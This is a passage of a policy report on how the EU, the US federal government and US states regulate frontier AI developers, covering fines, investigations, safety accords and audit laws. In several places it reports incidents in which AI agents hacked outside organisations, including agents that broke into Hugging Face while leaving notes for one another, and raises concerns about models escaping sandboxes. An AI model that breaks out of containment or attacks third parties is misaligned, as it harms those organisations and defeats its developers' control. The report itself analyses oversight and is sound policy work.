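If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. This article lets it ask a company to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which covers representatives of foreign companies, but omits the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern.

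The Commission may therefore have to test a model before it can insist on better safeguards, even if the company's own documents already show a weakness. But it does not need such a test to fine a company for breaking Article 55, and the power to restrict or recall a model does not explicitly require one. In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission temporarily block a model if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

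A company can avoid imposed measures by offering its own commitments during a structured dialogue. If the commitments address a systemic risk, the Commission may make them legally binding and declare that it has no further reason to act. This is the most direct way to turn a single company's voluntary safety promise into a legal obligation. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

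### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover for every offence on its list, including refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers and denying access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) incorrectly puts the maximum for refusing information at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, which would be €200 million for the same company.

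The difference affects whether a company would gain by hiding evidence. Suppose a company holds records that would prove a breach deserving the maximum fine of €600 million. If the limit for refusing to hand them over were 1 per cent, it could withhold them and risk a fine of €200 million instead. With a single limit for both offences, withholding the records would not lower the maximum fine.

The largest possible fine, €600 million, is only about 11 days of this company's turnover. If the company thought it had a one in four chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €150 million, which would outweigh only breaches worth less than that to it. Losing access to the European market could cost it much more. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, two months without access would cost it about €667 million in sales. The power to restrict or withdraw a model may therefore deter a large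 company more than the power to fine it.

The Commission must also make the fine proportionate to the seriousness and duration of the breach, so a first fine could be far below the maximum. Before imposing one, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act after the conduct ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

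### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

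Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the providers that received requests. She said some providers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The Commission then became more openly critical of companies whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers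 had lost control of models.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in a speech that day that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

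On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

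A formal investigation would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, but not that it had found a breach. The Commission can demand information, test models and request measures without opening one.

### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The incidents happened during training and testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them.

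However, Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. This duty would mean little if nothing that happened before release could count. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, though a company might do this as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

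One way to reconcile the two passages would be to exclude models that a company builds only for research, but hold the company responsible for risks it creates while developing or testing a model it sells. Anthropic's incidents could then be only partly covered, because they involved both Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. Coverage could depend on which models Anthropic was offering in the EU at the time, and in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

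The code probably cannot settle the dispute. Signatories promise to judge whether risks are acceptable before they continue development, which suggests they expected the rules to cover some work before release. But the code is a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act's duties, so it cannot extend those duties to models the Act leaves out.

Whether the Act covers tests before release matters because a model can be at its most dangerous during them. If the Act excludes tests entirely, the Commission could not regulate a model that hacked someone during a test a month before release, even though it could regulate the same model after release, when it refuses to help hackers.

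### Is dialogue real scrutiny?

A company can correct a weakness within days of a conversation with the regulator, while a formal case may take months or years. Its engineers may also speak more openly if they don't expect every answer to become evidence against them, which is valuable to a regulator that is still learning how frontier models work.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot see whether the AI Office asks difficult questions or what companies change as a result. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". The office left some companies out of its first requests, perhaps because it already had good answers from them or because it was reluctant to confront companies it knew well.

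A year of dialogue did not prevent the incidents of summer 2026, but that is not strong evidence that the AI Office deferred to companies. The office could not compel answers before August, and OpenAI's own staff missed warning signs. The office's response to the documents it received afterwards is better evidence of how it treats companies. It rejected voluntary disclosures as inadequate and used its legal powers to demand more, as a regulator should when dialogue is not enough.

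Staffing may limit how far the AI Office can take these assessments. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe in June 2026, reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

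Forty people would struggle to check the largest claims by themselves. Anthropic's wider search for incidents, for example, covered about 481 million records. To check it, the AI Office would have to rely on Anthropic's search tools, examine a sample or bring in outside experts. The office has some help from the Scientific Panel, to which the Commission appointed 60 specialists (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it where to look.

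The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that it will act, but slowly. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Christoph writes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes they persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. The team enforcing the Act was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in enforcing competition law.

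If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved at a similar pace. The cases could also end without fines. In November 2026, Meta settled a Digital Services Act case without a fine by agreeing to let users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). Three days later, the EU accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements (AFP, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026).

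OpenAI or Anthropic could seek a similar settlement under Article 93, but the Commission would find it harder to enforce. Anyone with a Facebook account can count the clicks needed to report a post, but checking whether a sandbox contains a model requires access to the company's systems. A binding promise to contain a model would therefore need to require the company to give the AI Office test records and the right to run its own escape tests.

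## How United States law and the White House treat companies' commitments

The European Commission can order a company to hand over documents or give access to a model, but no federal agency in the United States has a similar power designed for frontier AI. The White House relies on a voluntary pledge, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors also cover some of what AI companies say about safety.

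### The four points of the Joint Commitment

President Trump and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among them.

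Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
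4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but government examiners also inspect banks, and the accord does not provide for such inspections. Zuckerberg told reporters that the auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. None of the four points requires a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

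The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Basu (2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, nevertheless credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

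Some signatories may have to change very little. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. The accord could matter more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### Could outsiders tell whether companies met the deadlines?

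The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The White House now names SpaceX as the sixth company instead of xAI, because Musk has combined the two. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* had already called the signatory SpaceXAI in September.

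| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the team's leader | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether a named auditor confirms the contract | What the auditor may see and publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement itself | Whether the controls work |
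| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them | How demanding the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the company reports a meeting | What the committee saw and decided |

The roadmap is the easiest promise to check, because a company can keep it only by saying something in public. The board review is the weakest promise. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, so a company whose committee never met could still say it had tried.

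A promise to hire an auditor is more valuable, but a company could keep it by paying for three weeks of tests on one chatbot. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline, so a company could also sign a contract on 31 December and wait years for the results.

Another difficulty is that companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards, so the auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the company against. The auditor could help write the standards, but would then be less independent when applying them. An outside standard would avoid this problem. Deutscher mentions one that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with advice from several AI companies, but the accord does not specify that or any other standard for auditors to use.

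The Super Intelligence Force is the obvious body to check on progress. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice-chairs. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

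The force can ask a company for its audit report, but the accord does not empower it to require one. The government has some leverage as a large customer and could refuse to buy from a company that had not completed an audit. For now, the public will depend mainly on what companies choose to announce. Each company could answer most of the questions in the table in a single page by naming the auditor, describing what the auditor could examine and stating who would receive the findings.

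### What the state laws require

The state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
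| What a large developer must publish | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | Its safety framework | Its safety framework and, from 2028, audit summaries |
| Who checks whether it follows the framework | Nobody routinely | A new state office, but no compulsory outside audit | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |

In California, a developer's framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the danger from models that only its staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

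With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why. Every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

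Companies must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York will give companies 72 hours to report critical incidents.

California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen or tampered with, counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

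OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. OpenAI may therefore have had to report the break-in only under the last category. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that left notes for one another and slipped through a software service were deceiving the company, so one of the most serious known failures of control at an AI company might not have been reportable.

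The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. In August 2026, Anthropic learned of an attack one of its models had carried out in January. Even if the attack had been reportable, the deadline would not have started until August. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't look, so regulators should be wary of treating few reports as a sign of safety.

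### Fines and enforcement

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the state has already opened registration for them.

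These amounts are tiny for a frontier developer. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year in the first half of 2026. A fine of $1 million would be 0.005 per cent of that, or about 26 minutes of revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with the same revenue would be $600 million. To match it, California would have to prove 600 violations at $1 million each.

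The total fine could depend heavily on how a court counted violations. If staff used ten models before testing was complete, the court might count one violation of the company's framework or ten. A public finding that a company had broken its safety rules could also drive away customers, and people suing the company could use the finding as evidence. The fine itself, however, gives a company almost no reason to delay a profitable model.

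California appears not to have fined any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026. The law has come up in a private class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the case in San Francisco. They accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and, according to Duball, also cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. They cannot collect fines under SB 53 because only the attorney general can sue for them.

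OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex might have made a better test. The company may have broken the law as well as its promise if its Preparedness Framework required safeguards that the model lacked, and if that document was also its framework under SB 53. The attorney general would first have had to establish what the disputed clause meant.

### Who checks compliance in each state

SB 53 does not require regular inspections of developers. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can investigate a suspected breach, but there must first be a reason to suspect one. The law therefore relies heavily on employees, and it protects those who work on severe risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

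The office does have some expertise. Its AI science adviser, Michael Chen, read OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the Hugging Face break-in and called for a "third-party deep dive" into how the behaviour arose in training, MINT Research reports. METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded that subject. SB 53 does not let the office order such an examination, so Chen could only argue for one publicly.

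Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must commission independent audits of their compliance every year and publish summaries. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law with such a requirement. Officials and customers elsewhere will also be able to read the summaries, so the law could provide some checking for the whole country.

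The usefulness of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see, who chooses them and how much each company's framework promises.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic supported SB 53. To comply with the law, however, the company did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy but published a less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, the framework sets out levels of risk but no safeguards that Anthropic must apply at each level. It would therefore be difficult for Anthropic to violate the framework, and the company can violate its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking this part of the law.

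Critics see this as a side effect of fining companies for breaking their own rules, since precise promises are easier to enforce. Gallagher fears that if even Anthropic, the developer with the strongest reputation for safety, responds to the law by promising less, other companies will do the same. OpenAI also published a separate document for legal purposes in May 2026.

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025). The company uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

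This is a reasonable argument for having two documents, since a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious target may not set one, and safety teams need to be able to try methods that might fail. The argument is weaker for leaving so much out of the legal document, because Anthropic could have kept its most experimental aims voluntary and still made itself legally answerable for safeguards it was already using.

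The arrangement probably made less difference to Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. SB 53 makes a company follow its current rules but does not stop it from weakening them, so Anthropic could have removed the promise and published its reasons even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework.

SB 53 does cover the voluntary policy in one respect. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, wherever the statement appears. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out a test described in its voluntary policy, California could still take it to court. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

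### When a false safety claim is already illegal

A false claim about safety could also break laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in most industries. It considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

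Privacy policies are a useful precedent. For years, federal law didn't require most American websites to publish one, but if a company broke its own policy, the FTC treated that as deceiving its customers. Facebook settled an early case of this kind by accepting an FTC order on how it handled people's data. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

Not every safety claim is definite enough for this kind of case, as some invented examples show.

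| Claim | Would it be deceptive if untrue? |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Probably not, because it is too vague to disprove |
| "We tested this model for biological risks before release" | Yes, if it would affect customers' choices |
| "We will pause if our safeguards are not ready" | Mainly if the company did not intend to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after deciding not to |
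| "An independent auditor found our controls effective" | Yes, and it could also be deceptive if the auditor had examined only a few of them |

Under these rules, Anthropic did not deceive customers just by dropping its promise to pause, because it announced the change. A company that quietly abandoned the same promise but left it on its website would face more legal risk.

In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, which the state's laws against false advertising could cover. An activist had sued Nike over the statements, and Nike had argued that they were part of a public debate. The company settled before any court decided whether the statements were true. AI companies might make a similar argument about their safety frameworks.

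Securities law separately protects investors. In an ordinary fraud case, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to them, and that they lost money because of it. Companies face stricter rules for the documents they file when selling shares to the public, because buyers generally don't have to prove that the company knew a statement was false.

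Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so this stricter standard will apply to what it tells buyers about safety. OpenAI has delayed its public offering, but Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September. The ordinary fraud rules also cover private sales.

Basu reports that Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid the danger. But a company can still mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

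Boeing's 2022 settlement suggests that these laws can apply to statements about safety. The company agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft after two crashes that killed 346 people. It did not admit or deny the findings. The case also shows that this kind of enforcement can come after people have already died.

Regulators would need evidence from inside an AI company to prove that a safety claim was false. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions and produce documents, so it could obtain test records that an auditor might not get. But it may be unwilling to use this power. Duball observes that when Trump named agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Still, Ferguson, one of the task force's vice-chairs, became the FTC's chairman in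 2025. State attorneys general can also bring cases under their own consumer laws.

The Joint Commitment could have some indirect legal effect. No law obliges the signatories to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but a company that announces it has hired an independent one is making a factual claim to its customers and investors, and could face a lawsuit if the claim is false. That risk may also lead companies to announce as little as possible.

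### What Congress might add

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. A federal body could then examine a model without a company's invitation.

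Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could learn a great deal about a model but would have fewer fixed rules for judging the company.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The company would bear the burden of proof, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general has to prove a violation afterwards. But the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during training and testing, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

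The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to solving that problem because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could inspect training records and monitoring systems during the work. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

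All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. The White House, by contrast, recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification, according to Gallagher. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. Unless Congress or another state acts sooner, American law will first require audits of frontier developers in 2028, in Illinois.

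## Whether voluntary commitments speed up or delay binding rules

When seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023, Ee and O'Brien wrote that these might prove "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation. Lawmakers in three US states have since built on such promises. The US and British governments have relied on voluntary promises while putting off laws, but they also had other reasons for the delay.

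### How a promise can affect a law

Supporters of co-regulation hope that voluntary commitments will give lawmakers tested methods and wording to copy, while critics fear that they will delay binding rules and make them weaker. Companies that keep a costly commitment may also want a law that holds their rivals to it. Each of these effects would leave different evidence.

| Possible effect | Evidence that it happened |
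|---|---|
| Tests a method | Lawmakers require practices that worked for companies and leave out those that failed |
| Supplies a text | Lawmakers reuse its structure or wording and cite the promise |
| Creates allies | Companies that made the promise lobby for a law that covers their competitors |
| Makes law seem unnecessary | Undecided legislators drop a bill after the promise and give it as their reason |
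| Fixes a low standard | Lawmakers remove a stricter rule to match what companies already do |

The timing of a promise and a law is weak evidence of whether voluntary commitments speed up or delay binding rules. Companies tend to promise more when a law looks likely, so public alarm may cause both the promise and a later law. If no law follows, the bill may never have had the votes. The best evidence would be a record of what legislators intended before the promise and why they changed their minds.

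### From the Seoul promise to state law

The clearest case of lawmakers copying a promise is the duty to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies promised to do this in Seoul in May 2024, and within about two years California, New York and Illinois had made it compulsory for large developers. California's legislators justified the requirement in SB 53 by observing that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

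The idea that developers should write safety frameworks predates the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. In February 2024 Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed and which would have required large developers to write a safety and security protocol. The Seoul promise probably mattered more for the politics than as a source of the idea. By the time Wiener proposed a narrower law, many of the companies it would cover had publicly agreed to publish a framework, so they could hardly call the requirement unworkable.

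The states did not copy everything.

| Promise made in Seoul | What became of it in state law |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Compulsory for large developers, whether or not they signed |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Developers must explain their thresholds but still choose them |
| Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | California requires an explanation, and Illinois will require audits |
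| Stop work on a model if the risk stays too high | No general duty |

The companies' strongest promise was to stop, but it binds a developer in these states only if the developer writes it into its own legal framework. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

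This is some evidence that an early, modest law can keep later laws modest. But Illinois went further than California's earlier law by requiring audits.

### The federal law that was supposed to follow

The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House promised in the same text to pursue bipartisan legislation.

Congress never passed such a law. The nearest equivalent was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

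By their own terms, the 2023 commitments are therefore probably still in effect. They do not specify whether state or European rules would count as the regulation that ends them, or what should happen if federal regulation never comes. The companies also did not promise to support a law. A clause requiring them to renew the commitments every year, or to report on progress towards legislation, would at least have drawn attention to the delay.

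By September 2026 the White House expected even less, and in the Joint Commitment it treated later legislation as only a possibility.

### The Senate bill on the day of the pledge

On 29 September 2026, as Trump prepared to host company leaders, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill on frontier AI. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a proposed AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

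Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Senator Ted Cruz objected. The White House released the text of the Joint Commitment later that day.

The dates suggest that the pledge did not displace a law. Two weeks before the pledge, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) then reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the November elections had essentially gone. On the morning of the pledge, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that negotiations had stalled.

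Cruz's stated reasons also had little to do with the pledge. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, wanted a role for "independent judges", and said federal standards must address the patchwork of state laws. He added that he was still working with senators from both parties on a different bill about catastrophic risk. A single objection to a fast-track request is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted.

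House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is better evidence of delay. After the White House meeting, he praised the companies' principles and their layers of review but did not commit to any legislation. He and Trump had already opposed regulation, so the pledge probably gave them a better argument against it without changing their minds. Its effect on undecided members is harder to judge. Congress had three major proposals before it by early December, so the pledge had not ended interest in a law.

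### Companies that ask for a law

Some of the companies that made voluntary commitments now want government rules. Anthropic supported SB 53. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, when the bill would have required developers to bring outside evaluators into their work. Both companies may want their rivals to face the same rules.

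AI companies may also want to escape stricter rules elsewhere. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported outside testing before release, but under one national system instead of separate state laws. A draft Senate bill in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

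Company support is therefore most informative when the proposed law would impose new burdens on the company. A developer that backs a federal bill with compulsory audits and leaves state laws in place is probably trying to bind its rivals. If the bill instead requires only what the developer already does and cancels the Illinois audits, the developer may be reducing its own obligations.

### Britain's decision to seek international agreement first

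Britain planned to turn company promises into law. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that one aim was to make companies keep their voluntary agreements to let governments test models before release. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year.

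Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that the government then postponed the bill and widened it to cover copyright. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, four years after the Bletchley summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's aims as human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham accepted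 that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the summit, but the government has set no timetable for a bill.

There is a case for Britain waiting for a G20 agreement before it legislates, because most frontier developers are based abroad and would find one set of standards easier to follow than several. But the G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain could wait a long time for an agreement or get a very weak one. It could pass a law on testing and incident reports now and amend it if the G20 agreed on something better.

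Voluntary promises were probably not the main cause of the delay. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, warned that ministers might be trying to align with the Trump camp. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. The copyright dispute made the bill harder still. But voluntary testing may have made the bill less urgent, because ministers could point to the AI Security Institute's work without passing a law.

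Companies can also make commitments that depend on governments setting standards. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including Britain's, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This requires little of companies in countries whose authorities have no such standards.

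### When companies promise in order to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies might use voluntary action to head off regulation. Companies first choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government sets the rules. Companies can prevent the campaign by doing just enough voluntarily that organising is no longer worth the effort.

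In a simplified version, a campaign for a law is worthwhile if *q*(*L* − *V*) is greater than *K*, where *L* is the law's value to the public, *V* is the value of what companies do voluntarily, *q* is the chance that the campaign succeeds and *K* is its cost.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it costs 20 and has a 50% chance of success. If companies do nothing, a campaign brings an average gain of 50, so people will organise. If companies offer voluntary measures worth 60, the law would add only 40, and the average gain from a campaign falls to 20, which only covers its cost. The companies have then prevented a law, but the public gets 60 instead of the 30 it could expect, after costs, from campaigning if companies did nothing.

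Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which this kind of self-regulation leaves both sides better off. They also found that releases of toxic chemicals fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

The public is worse off if companies can weaken the campaign. If lobbying cuts the campaign's chance of success to one in four, companies can prevent the campaign with measures worth only 20. This is a realistic concern because AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on American elections.

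The model also depends on the public knowing what a company's safeguards are worth. Suppose people value them at 60 when they are really worth 30. A campaign would bring an average gain of 35 for a cost of 20, but nobody organises one because people overvalue the safeguards they already have. Citizens who can't check safety claims may therefore accept too little.

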